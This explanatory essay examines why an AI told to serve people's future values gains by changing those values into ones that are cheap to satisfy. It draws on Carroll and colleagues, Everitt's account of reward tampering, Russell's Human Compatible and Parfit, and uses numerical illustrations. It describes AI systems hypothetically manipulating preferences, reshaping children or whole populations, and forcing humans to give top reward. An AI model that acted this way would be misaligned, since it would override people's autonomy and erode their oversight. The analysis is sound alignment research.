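# Why an AI told to serve people's future values may change those values to ones it can easily satisfy

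## How a target of future values rewards changing those values

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act according to what people want or value. Anyone who builds such a system has to decide what it should serve, which is called its alignment target. The target could be a user's instructions, what the user meant by them, or, more broadly, the values of a person or a whole society. Values here means what people want for their lives and for the world. Most technical papers use the word "preferences", which differ from values mainly in how long they last.

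People's values change over time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists this "dynamic" problem beside two more familiar ones, deciding what the target ought to be and finding out what people in fact want. One response is to have the AI serve the values people will hold later, so that it does not lock in today's values. But an AI can change people's values, so if its score depends on their later values, it can score well by making them want what is easy to provide. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised this worry in 2019. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Carroll, Foote and colleagues including Russell, proved that the incentive arises in a class of mathematical models.

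### The date at which an AI reads values

Carroll and colleagues begin with an example. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. Should the assistant follow her earlier preference or her current one?

People face a version of this problem without AI. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a philosophical blog post, asks which values should guide someone deciding whether to adopt a child or to emigrate, given that values shift over time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how people's moral preferences change over time, raises the question for AI designers and notes that a mistake is more serious in moral matters than in film recommendations.

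An AI's designers choose the date of the values it serves. If each year of its service is scored separately and the scores are added up, four targets differ only in whose judgment sets each year's score.

| Target | Values that judge the AI's work in a given year | Alice's fast food | Can the AI move the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Those held at one fixed date | A failure, however long ago she made the rule | No |
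| Rolling | Those held in that same year | A failure at first, a success once she has changed | Yes, for the years after the change |
| Values people end up with | Those held at the end of the whole period | A success from the first day, if she ends up at ease with it | Yes, for the whole record |
| No-AI baseline | Those she would have held that year had the AI done nothing | Depends on whether she would have dropped the rule unaided | No |

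Carroll and colleagues use the technical names initial, real-time, final and natural-shifts reward. Nobody can know for certain what Alice would have come to want without the AI, so the no-AI baseline includes every set of values she might have reached and weights each by its probability.

Moral views change, and Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether anyone would want the present world run on the prejudices of past centuries. A snapshot of people's values can also become badly suited to new conditions. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, point to ageing populations, industrialisation and sudden technological breakthroughs as possible causes.

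A target is future-indexed if it scores the AI by the values people actually hold later, whatever caused them. The purest case is a target of end values, the values people end up with. A rolling target works the same way for every moment after the present, but it discourages influence somewhat because it penalizes the AI for whatever people dislike about being changed, for as long as they dislike it. A target of end values has no such penalty, which is why Carroll and colleagues expect it to give "even more of a carte blanche" for influence.

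An AI could instead serve a weighted sum of the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) finds no obvious way to set the weights. The paper also warns that an AI that simply serves current preferences may end up shifting them.

### The argument in premises

The case against future-indexed targets has four premises.

1. What the AI does can change what people later value.
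2. Some values that people could come to hold are cheaper to satisfy than the ones they would otherwise hold, and the saving exceeds the cost of bringing the change about.
3. The target counts a satisfied value the same, however the person came to have it.
4. The AI searches over its possible plans, including plans that change people, and takes the one that scores highest.

The best plan for an AI told to serve people's future values therefore includes changing their values to ones that are easier to satisfy. Values an AI brings about for this reason are called manufactured values. An objective has an influence incentive when every best-scoring plan changes people's values.

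*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general account that fits this reasoning. It defines an AI as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if the AI can cause it and the event would raise the reward the AI observes. A causal diagram can rule out such a goal but can't establish one. If an arrow runs from the AI's actions through people's minds to its score, changing their minds might raise the score. Whether it would depends on the quantities involved, which is why the premise about values that are easier to satisfy has to mention the effort required.

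*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that values are malleable and that AI systems have a growing capacity to affect how they change. The premise requires only that the AI can move values in a direction it can predict, and that they stay changed long enough to be worth the effort. A flattering reply that wins a good rating but doesn't otherwise change the user does not meet this requirement. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) makes this distinction, using "gaming" for the exploitation of users' feedback and "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes of value. Only lasting changes leave the AI with a person who is easier to satisfy. According to *REALab* (2020), which presents a platform for testing such behaviour, any search that optimises feedback favours large and long-lasting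 effects, although designers may also find these easier to block in advance. The premise would fail if people's lasting values resisted every feasible method or changed in ways no planner could foresee, which is plausible for some values but hard to believe of all of them.

Someone who wants a quiet room is easier to satisfy than someone who wants a yacht. Whether an AI gains by making people want the room instead of the yacht depends on how much credit its target gives for satisfying each, and many proposals give equal credit. In Hibbard's scheme, each person rates possible futures from 0 to 1, on the principle of one person, one vote, so someone content with little can still give a rating of 1. Counting intensity instead would not obviously help, since the AI could then gain by making people want the quiet room more intensely.

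An AI scored on how well it satisfies people's future values would gain nothing by changing those values if it could fully satisfy the ones people already have. But some wants conflict, and no amount of wealth can satisfy them all. Two people cannot both win the same election, and a person who wants to outrank the neighbours needs neighbours who rank lower. In such cases, changing what one of the people wants may be the only way for the AI to raise its score.

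*Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that a standard of satisfying expressed preferences does not distinguish a system that respects human agency from one that gains compliance by shaping what people want. Designers could make the target distinguish them by adding a condition about where preferences come from. The target could also distinguish them without that condition if people who live later object to having been shaped. Such an objection is a meta-preference, meaning a preference about how one's preferences may be formed or changed. If it is strong, people whose values were changed could count as dissatisfied even while they receive everything else they want.

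How much protection this gives depends on whose objection it is. In Carroll and colleagues' continuation of Alice's story, the assistant learns in training that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than endlessly encouraging her to eat well. The earlier Alice might be horrified by the result, but the later Alice approves of it, and a target of end values counts only the later Alice's judgment. So the objection has to survive the change in her values, and an AI able to change what Alice thinks about food may well be able to change what she thinks about having been influenced. To survive, the objection would have to take more effort to remove than the AI saves by changing her values.

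The AI doesn't need a theory of human nature or a wish to deceive in order to change people's values. Training that rewards a high score may favour behaviour that happens to change people, and Everitt and colleagues leave open whether an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to exploit opportunities to do this. The premise that the AI optimises would fail for a system that settles for a good enough plan, plans over too short a period, or never considers how people change in response to it.

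In the population model in Tomašev and colleagues, AI assistants influence people's values without searching for values that are easier to satisfy. Each simulated person has an assistant that keeps a running record of that person's values and pulls the person towards the record. This can cause lock-in, where an AI keeps values in place after people would otherwise have revised them. For an AI to push people towards easily satisfied values, it must also be searching for a higher score.

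The objective rewards changing people's future values, but a system trained on it will not necessarily find the highest-scoring plan, and a weak system may never come close. Making the system more capable does not remove the problem, because a better planner is more likely to find that plan.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI needs 10 units of resources a year to satisfy a value a person already holds. It would need 1 unit a year to satisfy an easier value, plus 30 units once, at the start, to convert the person to it. Satisfying the easier value counts for as much as satisfying the original.

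Over *T* years, leaving a person alone takes 10*T* units of resources, and converting the person takes 30 + *T*. Conversion takes fewer resources when 30 + *T* < 10*T*, which is when *T* is more than 3⅓ years.

| Years | Cost of leaving the person alone | Cost of converting the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 31 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 |
| 4 | 40 | 34 |
| 10 | 100 | 40 |

An AI that plans three years ahead leaves people as they are, but one that plans four years ahead converts them. In general, suppose the existing value costs *h* a year to satisfy, the easy one costs *e* a year, and the conversion costs *k*. Over *T* years of planning, converting people costs less than leaving them as they are when *k* < (*h* − *e*)*T*. A large gap in yearly costs or a long horizon can therefore justify a very expensive conversion. An unreliable method lengthens the horizon needed but doesn't rule out conversion.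 If the method works on half the people, the condition becomes 30 < 4.5*T*, which is met when the AI plans at least seven years ahead.

If the AI has a million units, ten years and more people than it can serve, it can either use 100 units each to satisfy 10,000 people with their values unchanged, or use 40 units each to change the values of 25,000 people and satisfy the new ones. How each plan looks depends on who judges it.

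| Plan | People satisfied, by the values they hold at the end | People satisfied, by the values they held at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Leave values alone | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Convert | 25,000 | 0 |

Converting people's values scores two and a half times as high as leaving them alone under the future-indexed target, but zero by the values people had when the AI began its work. The zero rests on the assumption that the easy substitute has no value under the original values. If it had some, the score would be higher, but the AI has no reason to choose such a substitute unless it is also the easiest to provide.

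There is still a case for conversion, because leaving values alone serves 10,000 people and gives nothing to the other 15,000 whom conversion would have reached. If those 15,000 would have spent ten years frustrated, it is not obvious that leaving their values alone treats them better, and we can't settle that by comparing the number of people served.

Resentment would change the AI's choice only if at least 15,000 of the 25,000 converted people (60 per cent) resented the conversion enough to count as dissatisfied. The AI could also spend to prevent that resentment. Over ten years, conversion stays ahead as long as its total one-off cost is below 90 units per person, which leaves nearly 60 units per person for making people glad of the change.

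A mixed target, which gives weight *w* to people's original values and the rest to their final ones, has the same threshold. Leaving people alone scores 10,000 at any weight, because their original and final values are the same. Converting them scores 25,000 × (1 − *w*), which is higher until *w* reaches 0.6. A small weight on the original values would not remove the incentive here, and the weight needed rises with a longer horizon or a substitute that is easier to provide.

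### Influence over a whole population

The example assumes that the AI converts one person at a time and that each conversion takes a fixed amount of effort. When the AI serves a whole society, that effort can fall in three ways, the last of which doesn't involve anyone changing their mind.

Much of the cost of influence does not grow with the audience. Suppose a campaign costs 3 million units however many people it reaches. For 100,000 people, that is 30 units each, as before, and the campaign recovers its cost in the fourth year. For 10 million people, it is 0.3 units each, and the saving of 9 units per person per year covers that within the first year. People also influence one another. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, each person drifts towards the average values of their nearest neighbours in a social network. If real societies work similarly, early converts will shift some other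 people's values at no extra cost to the campaign.

The AI could also shape the values of newcomers, such as children. Children are still forming their values, so the AI has no settled ones to overcome, and steering them toward one set of values rather than another might take almost no extra effort. *How AI could workaround goals if rated by people*, a short forum post, describes AI that helps to raise children, and suggests that after twenty or thirty years most people's values could have drifted from those of the present, leaving the AI freer in its choice of goals. Tomašev and colleagues cite research linking people's values to how secure life was in their formative years, with scarcity favouring conformity and security, and stability favouring autonomy and self-expression. An AI that helped to allocate housing or income would therefore influence children's values even without trying to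 teach or persuade anyone.

Newcomers also make it impossible to use the check from the illustration, which scored both plans by the original values, because a child has no original values. One could ask the parents, or ask what the child would have valued if the AI had done nothing, but both standards come from outside the child's own life.

The remaining way for an AI to change the values it serves is to change who exists. Policies on housing, migration or fertility treatment affect which people are born and where they live, and a target that counts whoever is present later rewards the AI for producing a population that is easy to please. To prevent this, Hibbard fixed the list of people whose values count, so that the AI would gain nothing by creating new humans whose values are easier to satisfy. Deaths can also raise the AI's score. If nine people are fully satisfied and a tenth is not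 satisfied at all, the average is 0.9, and if the dead are not counted, the tenth person's death raises it to 1. Hibbard's scheme therefore keeps dead people on the list with a score of zero. But the list must change eventually, and Hibbard wanted the values of later generations to count too. A rule against manipulating people would not solve this problem, because an AI can change the make-up of a population without changing any one person's values.

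### How this differs from wireheading

Wireheading means raising the measure of success directly instead of achieving what it was meant to measure. The name refers to experiments from the 1950s in which rats could press a button to stimulate an electrode in their brain's pleasure centre. Everitt and colleagues recount that the rats became addicted to the button and even forgot to eat and sleep. For AI systems, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as interference with how a system computes or observes its rewards, and distinguishes it from the broader problem of exploiting a badly chosen measure. A well-known case near the border between the two is a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that the object looked grasped.

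An AI that changes people's values to ones it can easily satisfy is doing something similar to wireheading, because both raise its score in a way the designers did not intend. In 2001 Hibbard proposed an AI that would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language and treat it as its reward. He conceded in a later book that such an AI might alter people so that they express more happiness, and called this "another form of the wireheading".

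The classification hides a difference between the two cases. When the gripper fools the camera, it hasn't picked anything up, and a second camera would reveal that. In the illustration above, every reading is accurate, so better sensors and protected code would not catch anything. The 25,000 people really do hold the easy value, the AI really does provide what they want, and an auditor who interviewed them would find them satisfied. The AI has changed the values by which it is judged, and a target of future values, taken literally, gives the new values full authority.

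Everitt and colleagues' account of tampering helps explain what goes wrong when an AI changes people's values to ones it can easily satisfy. They argue that designers rely on conditions, stated or unstated, under which the implemented measure will come to match the intended one, and that an AI tampers when it causes one of those conditions to fail. Someone who tells an AI to serve people's future values presumably assumes that people will arrive at those values by living, arguing and learning, and that the AI won't choose values for them because they are easy to satisfy. An AI that does so breaks this assumption, but the objective doesn't include the assumption, and adding it would require specifying which influences on people's values are acceptable.

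The two problems become the same in the extreme case. A converted person in the illustration still takes 1 unit a year to satisfy, because the easy value still requires something of the world. If that amount falls to zero, the AI produces people who are satisfied by any state of affairs, and their approval carries no more information than a sensor stuck at its highest reading. Short of that extreme, the usual remedy for wireheading transfers badly. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that judge any proposed change to their reward function by their current function, and so see no gain in changing it. When the judge is a human population, the equivalent is to fix its present values permanently, which would leave the AI serving outdated values, the problem that targeting future values was supposed to avoid.

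## Russell on machines that change human preferences

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) devotes six pages to changing preferences. The book, written for general readers, argues against the usual way of building AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Russell thinks nobody can write such an objective down completely. He proposes machines whose only aim is to realise human preferences. These machines start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. His running example is a robot, Robbie, that serves a woman named Harriet.

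Russell uses "preferences" to mean preferences about how one's whole future life goes, not passing wishes. He imagines Harriet watching films of two possible future lives and picking one (page 237). In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he describes a request for coffee as a small, local sign of a much larger preference structure, which the machine should serve as a whole.

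### From changing morals to machines that change people

"Time and change" (pages 240 to 245) begins with the point that no sensible person today would want to live by the preferences of second-century Roman society, with its gladiators, slavery and massacres. Later generations may find present attitudes to animals just as repulsive, so machines have to follow changes in what people prefer. Russell thinks his principles already allow for this, because they require machines to serve "the current preferences of current humans" (page 241) rather than one idealised set of preferences or those of designers who may be long dead.

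In an endnote on page 320, Russell considers that the people of 2019 might want to bind machines to their own preferences, to avoid pandering to the shallow ones of 2099. He compares this to a constitution that allows no amendments. If the people of 2099 decide "after suitable deliberation" to override the old preferences, he thinks they should be able to, since they have to live with the consequences. The main text leaves out this important condition about deliberation.

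Russell then asks where preferences come from. Human biology has stayed fairly constant, so he attributes what it doesn't explain to culture and family. Children quite possibly work out what their parents and peers want by watching them, and then adopt those preferences. Media, governments, friends and employers continue to change people's preferences in adulthood. For example, he suggests that many supporters of the Third Reich may not have started out genocidal.

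On this account, a ban on machines affecting human preferences would amount to a ban on useful machines, because any useful machine changes what people experience and every experience affects their preferences. The economist John Harsanyi defended a principle of preference autonomy, which seems to support such a ban by implying that everyone is entitled to the preferences they have and that nobody else should change them.

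### Learning a preference and acquiring one

Russell distinguishes preference update from preference change. In an update, a person learns something about the preferences they already had. Russell had never eaten durian, which some people rank above all other fruits and others compare to sewage, so he didn't know whether he would like it. Tasting it would be an update. In a preference change, a person comes to prefer something else without learning anything about their earlier preferences. His extreme examples are drugs and brain surgery.

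Preference updates cause little trouble for Russell's scheme. He cites algorithms in which Robbie the robot and Harriet the human both learn what Harriet wants (page 237). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that such models still assume Harriet has a true underlying preference to discover. They don't show how an AI should help someone whose well-informed preferences themselves change, whether through drift, by choice or in some larger transformation.

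Changes in preferences raise two problems (page 242). First, it is unclear whether a decision should follow Harriet's preferences at the time or those she will have afterwards. Doctors already face this problem, because people's views about treatment and end-of-life care often shift dramatically once they are seriously ill. Second, it is hard to see why anyone would choose to change their preferences. If Harriet prefers A to B and knows that some experience would make her prefer B, having that experience will lead her to pick B, which she doesn't now want. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that they would act on the preferences he had before he heard the Sirens. *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, a review of the book, describes the puzzle as very deep and raises the question of how it could be permissible to make someone who prefers A prefer B.

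Russell admits that it is sometimes difficult to tell whether a person has learned more about the preferences she already had (update) or acquired new ones (change). Suppose Harriet refuses durian on Monday and asks for it on Friday, after the robot Robbie has slipped a little into her food each day. She may have discovered that she likes durian, or she may have come to like it because Robbie kept feeding it to her. Her behaviour is the same either way, and behaviour is Robbie's main evidence of her preferences. A machine that gets credit for helping her discover her preferences could therefore count a preference it created as one she discovered.

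The best reply is to look for evidence from before the experience. Russell imagines Robbie detecting a genetic predisposition to hate durian before Harriet has tried any. This might work for a taste in food, but the equivalent for a political conviction or a religious faith is much less obvious.

### Two meanings of "current preferences"

Russell writes on page 243 that a machine might deliberately change what people prefer "to make the preferences easier to satisfy", and he refers back to social media algorithms that maximise clicks. Whether a machine built on his principles would do the same depends on what "current" means.

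If a robot, Robbie, is told to satisfy the preferences of a person, Harriet, that could mean the preferences she has today or those she has each year, which may change. Suppose Harriet wants something that Robbie can only half provide, so each year of service scores 0.5. Robbie could instead spend one year changing her preferences, providing nothing in the meantime. She would then want something Robbie can provide in full, so each later year would score 1 by her new preferences but 0 by her old ones.

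| Robbie's plan for ten years | Score if today's preferences judge every year | Score if each year's preferences judge that year |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Harriet's preferences alone | 5 | 5 |
| Spend the first year changing them | 0 | 9 |

With a rolling target, changing Harriet wins whenever Robbie plans more than two years ahead.

The book gives some support to each reading. If preferences rank whole future lives, Harriet's present preferences already rank the lives in which Robbie changes her, and she may rank them very low, which favours the snapshot. But Russell uses the Roman example to argue against letting old preferences govern later people, which favours the rolling target.

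Robbie could also take a new snapshot of Harriet's preferences every morning and judge the whole future by it. Robbie would then have no reason to make her easier to please, but would have a reason to keep her preferences from changing, because if they changed, later plans would work towards things she doesn't want today. This would lock in her current preferences, unless she now prefers to stay free to change her mind. Many people probably do prefer that, and this seems the best defence of Russell's phrase. But room for moral change would then depend on people wanting it, and a society sure of its own morals might not want any.

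The machine's uncertainty is another possible defence. In Russell's model, which he calls an assistance game, a person and a machine share a payoff, but the machine is uncertain what the payoff is. In chapter 8 (pages 206 to 208), he considers machines that learn from human rewards, and predicts that a capable one would take control of the people and force them to always give it the highest reward. His solution is for the machine to treat each reward as a report about what people want. A forced report carries no information, so the machine gains nothing by forcing one.

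In the post *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader takes this to be Russell's answer to the worry about controlling preferences as well, and doesn't find it convincing. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an engineering college, state directly that a robot in an assistance game is worse off if it modifies the human. That holds while Harriet's preferences stay fixed and Robbie can only corrupt the evidence about them. It fails if Robbie can change the preferences themselves and the target is rolling, because Harriet's approval is then accurate evidence of her new preferences.

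Russell's proof that an uncertain machine will let people switch it off has the same limit. Let *u* be the value to Harriet of something Robbie proposes to do. If Robbie goes ahead, the expected value is the average of *u*. If Robbie lets Harriet decide, she stops it whenever *u* is negative, so those cases count as zero and the average is at least as high (page 316). But the proof assumes that Robbie is uncertain about *u* and can't change it. If Robbie first makes Harriet like the plan, she has no reason to switch Robbie off. Russell seems aware of the gap, since another endnote suggests extending the model to a Harriet whose preferences "have not yet been formed" (page 317).

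### Preferences about how preferences change

Russell suggests, as "one possible solution," that machines could learn people's meta-preferences (p. 243). He limits these to preferences about how one's preferences change, rather than what they change to. If Harriet says she would like to want less cake, he argues, she already prefers a future with less cake and needs help acting on that preference.

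This may be too hasty, since Carroll and colleagues mention a 2001 theory of welfare by George that relies on second-order preferences. Under that theory, wanting to want less cake could count in its own right. Russell's treatment also leaves a loophole, because a machine could describe almost any change it makes as bringing Harriet's behaviour into line with what she really prefers.

Russell's examples of acceptable ways to change one's preferences include travelling widely, joining an intellectual community that explores many moral traditions, and spending time alone to think. He calls these processes "preference-neutral", meaning that a person who goes through one doesn't expect it to push their preferences in any particular direction. Neutrality alone doesn't make a process acceptable, since few people expect to improve their preferences by hitting themselves on the head. Going through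 an acceptable process is like running an experiment, because you can't predict the result but expect to be better off in your new state of mind.

This partly answers the puzzle of why anyone would choose to change. Harriet chooses a year abroad without knowing what she will prefer when she gets back, so she never chooses to swap A for B. But Russell doesn't say whether she should expect to be better off by the preferences she leaves with or by those she comes home with. If he means the first, the year abroad is mostly a way of learning how to satisfy preferences she already had. If he means the second, a machine that picks her destination gets credit for satisfying whatever preferences she ends up with, which is the problem of the rolling target again.

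Russell has doubts about nudging, the practice of arranging choices so that people choose "better", which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised in *Nudge*. If people keep up the new behaviour after the nudge is removed, something in them has changed, perhaps their preferences. Each nudge also depends on somebody's definition of a better life. He would rather build tools that show people the long-term consequences of their decisions and help them act on the preferences they have.

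The passage ends with a warning about deliberately changing people's preferences worldwide. Russell suggests that every high-school student might live for a few months in at least two other cultures. He expects people to want to go further, with reforms that increase altruism and reduce sadism, pride and envy. He finds the idea tempting and quotes Aristotle on making citizens good, but urges extreme caution.

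His formula for altruism (page 319) shows that a machine could gain from such reforms too. Alice's utility is her own well-being plus Bob's well-being multiplied by a number *C*, which measures how much she cares about him. Bob's utility works the same way. If each has a well-being of 10 and *C* is 0, their utilities add up to 20. If *C* is 0.5, each has a utility of 15 and the total is 30, although neither's well-being has changed. A machine that adds up utilities therefore scores higher by making people care more about each other. Most of us would like kinder neighbours, so the incentive doesn't always favour bad values. But the total keeps growing as *C* rises, even past the point where concern for others becomes self-neglect.

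### Objections to meta-preferences

As with Alice, a machine that can change what Harriet wants may also be able to remove her objection to covert persuasion. The best reply is to judge each change by the meta-preferences she held before it, much as a constitutional amendment has to pass under the existing rules. Covertly removing her objection would then violate it, because she held it before the change. This reply has two weaknesses. Somebody must record her meta-preferences before the machine has influenced them. A long series of permitted changes could also leave her with preferences she would never have agreed to at the start, because each change is judged only by the meta-preferences she has after the previous one.

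It is also unclear who decides which processes are neutral. Russell's definition depends on what the person expects, but a capable machine may be able to predict more than the person can. For example, there might be a hundred possible trips whose effects Robbie can foresee and Harriet can't. If Robbie books the one that will leave her easiest to please, that choice isn't neutral, even though every trip is neutral as far as Harriet can tell.

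One could require neutrality according to the best available forecast, including the machine's own, or let Harriet choose the trip. But the stricter forecast test might rule out nearly everything. Education and debate often move people in fairly predictable directions, which is partly why societies pay for them, and Russell expects some readers to disagree strongly that his examples are neutral.

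*Constructive Alignment* proposes a method that doesn't require the machine to be neutral. The method compares the preferences we would expect people to have under the machine's influence with those they would have under some baseline, and limits how far and how quickly the two may diverge. When nobody can observe the preferences directly, it can compare the choices people would make in a fixed situation. For a teaching machine, the baseline might be a human tutor, which would allow the machine to have the ordinary effects of good teaching. Somebody still has to choose the baseline, and according to the paper, the right one varies with culture and stage of development. Stating the baseline at least lets people debate that choice.

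People's meta-preferences will also conflict. One parent may think a year abroad is the best education there is, while another fears it will make a child lose their faith. For adults, Russell's discussion of differing tastes suggests a reasonable answer. He says a robot can avoid cooking meat for a vegetarian household and still cook it for the neighbours (page 212). A machine could likewise apply each person's meta-preferences to that person alone. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) applies the idea to systems that choose what people see online, and argues that learning users' meta-preferences would help such systems respect users' autonomy.

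Following each person's own meta-preferences stops working when one decision influences many people, as with a school curriculum, or shapes children too young to have meta-preferences. Weighing everyone's meta-preferences together would let a majority decide how a minority's children form their values. Legislatures and schools already do something like that, and it may be best to leave such decisions with them, since voters can at least remove a government.

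### Rules against manipulation, and Russell's later statements

In chapter 10, Russell predicts rules for how machines interact with people, including bans on designs that consistently manipulate preferences or cause addiction (page 252). He expects an industry used to working without rules to find the change painful. He notes that businesses already mould preferences through advertising and even chemical addiction, and that society accepts this (page 249). A ban would need a definition of manipulation, so regulators would have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, which meta-preferences also leave unresolved.

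Russell's writing after the book describes the same problem but says less about how to solve it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* distinguishes the philosophical problem of deciding for someone whose preferences change from the practical problem of ensuring that AI systems have no incentive to change them. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average over time. He warns that the machine might gradually mould people's preferences by subtly influencing their environment, and compares this with the way propaganda makes people compliant with those in power. Neither essay mentions meta-preferences.

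In an interview with the World Economic Forum (2022), Russell said that nudging someone hundreds of times a day, for days on end, can change their beliefs and preferences a great deal. Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* records a February 2025 talk in which Russell asked whether AI systems should respect preferences that other people have manipulated for their own benefit, a question the book's phrase about current preferences had left open.

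Russell has grown more critical of the word "alignment". In a 2023 talk, *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, he rejected the idea of aligning a machine with people once and then letting it go, because machines will always be quite uncertain about what people prefer. In October 2026, after OpenAI scrapped a model that had been deceptive in tests, The Information interviewed him for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, he called perfect alignment unattainable and regretted using the word "alignment" in 2014. He also called for governments to certify models before release, as they do passenger aircraft.

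Russell does not withdraw his proposal about meta-preferences in any of this work. His position changed most clearly on whether to serve the preferences of a person's present or future self. In 2019 he wrote that his principles accommodate changing preferences "in a natural way", but by 2022 he was presenting this choice as an open research problem.

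## Is it a failure if the changed people are satisfied?

An AI that makes people easier to please is a problem for future-indexed targets only if satisfying the values it created is worth less than the target's score implies, and it isn't obvious that it is. The 25,000 converted people in the numerical illustration get what they want, and Alice, in Carroll and colleagues' story, ends up endorsing the assistant's influence on her. If these people are content, it is hard to say whom the AI has harmed.

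### The case that nothing has gone wrong

Every value has causes outside the person who holds it, such as the family and culture that Russell describes. In *Nudging for changing selves*, a paper on when governments may steer people's choices, Pettigrew (2022) adds that people who choose some of their values do so on the basis of other values, and they can't have chosen all of those. Many liberal philosophers therefore require only that free people endorse their values after reflecting on them and on how they came to have them, not that they be the sole authors of those values. A converted person could meet that condition.

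Ordinary choices can change people's values too. In Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Aneri must choose whether to become a conservation officer or a police officer. The police job would frustrate her as she is now, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people's values tend to adapt to their work, and she would probably come to value conformity more. The police job would then suit her slightly better than the conservation job suits her now, and few people would call her later contentment fake.

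In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone's Life Go Best”*, Heathwood imagines that a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career. None of it appeals to you, and you could never go back. But a pill would gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life. You would then have far more of what you want than if you refused. Heathwood wouldn't take the offer, but thinks the new life would be better for anyone who did.

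His reason is that we should judge each possible life by the desires the person would have while living it. If we instead used the desires people actually have, the new life would be worse than the old one for anyone who refused the pill and better for anyone who took it. We would also have to say that nobody benefits from trying a cuisine they don't yet want, even if they would love it.

A rolling target measures how well a life goes in much the way Heathwood recommends, so on his theory of welfare it is roughly the right measure. But he also thinks it can be rational to refuse the better life, so one can still object when an AI imposes that life on someone who would have refused it.

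Later endorsement can't by itself settle whether the change was a failure, because a procedure can make people endorse anything. In the forum post *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, Sotala imagines rewiring someone to feel excruciating pain and to seek more of it. The victim's later wish to continue doesn't show that refusing was a mistake. One reader objected that people who refuse sushi and then love it do seem to have been mistaken. Another replied that those people had wrongly predicted they would dislike the taste, whereas someone who refuses wireheading may correctly predict that they would enjoy it. Manufactured values are more like wireheading in this respect, because people could know that conversion would leave them content and still not want it.

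### Parfit's drug

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984, page 497) imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire and the injection are neither pleasant nor painful, but going without for an hour would hurt. You will always have enough of the drug, and you will otherwise spend each day as you do now.

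Some theories measure how well a life goes by adding up the strength of every fulfilled desire and subtracting the strength of every unfulfilled one. Parfit imagines getting you addicted to a drug, so that you wake each morning with a strong desire for another dose, which he always supplies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fulfilling this desire adds 10 points a day and your unfulfilled wish not to be an addict subtracts 2. On these theories, the drug improves your life by 8 points a day, or nearly 3,000 a year. Parfit finds it implausible that he would be doing you a favour.

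The case also shows that an AI scored this way could leave people's hard-to-satisfy values in place and add a strong craving that is easy to satisfy.

Ignoring desires that people would rather not have would imply that agony isn't bad for the person suffering it. Someone in agony has a strong desire for it to stop, and would rather not have that desire.

Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become addicted to the drug, and once addicted you would prefer to stop. Since the daily cravings don't count separately, the drug makes your life worse. The preferences Russell means are similar, since they are about whole future lives.

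Heathwood doubts that the case works. Someone who badly wants an injection, knows they are getting it and keeps wanting it throughout would surely enjoy it. Parfit's own account of pleasure implies this, because it counts any experience as pleasant if the person wants it while having it. Taking the drug then seems like drinking a daily coffee, and the wish to be rid of it seems like guilt about an innocent pleasure.

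That is a good reply to Parfit's case, but he stipulates that the rest of your life stays the same. An AI with limited resources would have no reason to keep it the same. If it could make a craving strong enough to dominate the total, it would gain little by using resources on your friendships or your work.

### When the standard for judging lives changes too

In Parfit's example, you always regret the addiction. You would prefer the life without the drug whichever life you led, so the whole-life view gives a clear answer. Now suppose the drug also removes the regret. You would then prefer a life free of addiction if you never took the drug, but the life of an addict if you did. These two global preferences conflict, and the whole-life view needs some way to choose between them.

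Parfit discusses a harmless conflict of this kind. He could go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would be glad of either choice, so he compares how glad he would be. If he would be very glad to have read the play but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, reading gives him the better evening.

With the modified drug, this comparison favours whichever life produces the stronger approval. If your gladness at being free of the drug would have a strength of 3, and your gladness at being addicted a strength of 9, addiction counts as the better life for you. The whole-life view therefore protects people only while an AI can't change how they judge whole lives. An AI that can change those judgements gains by making people passionately glad of what it did.

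A defender could judge the change by the values people held before it. Parfit quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who considered defining a person's good as what they would want now if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every option. On this definition, the change is bad for anyone who would still refuse it once fully informed. Sidgwick rejected the definition because even a fully informed person might want something irrational.

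The standard may also require more imagination than people have. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (Sebo and Paul, 2021) discusses experiences that change what we care about in ways we can't fully anticipate. Someone facing such a change may not know enough to judge it. The standard also still relies on a person's values at a single moment, so it gives no authority to values they could acquire only by living through the change.

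### Preferences that adapt to what is available

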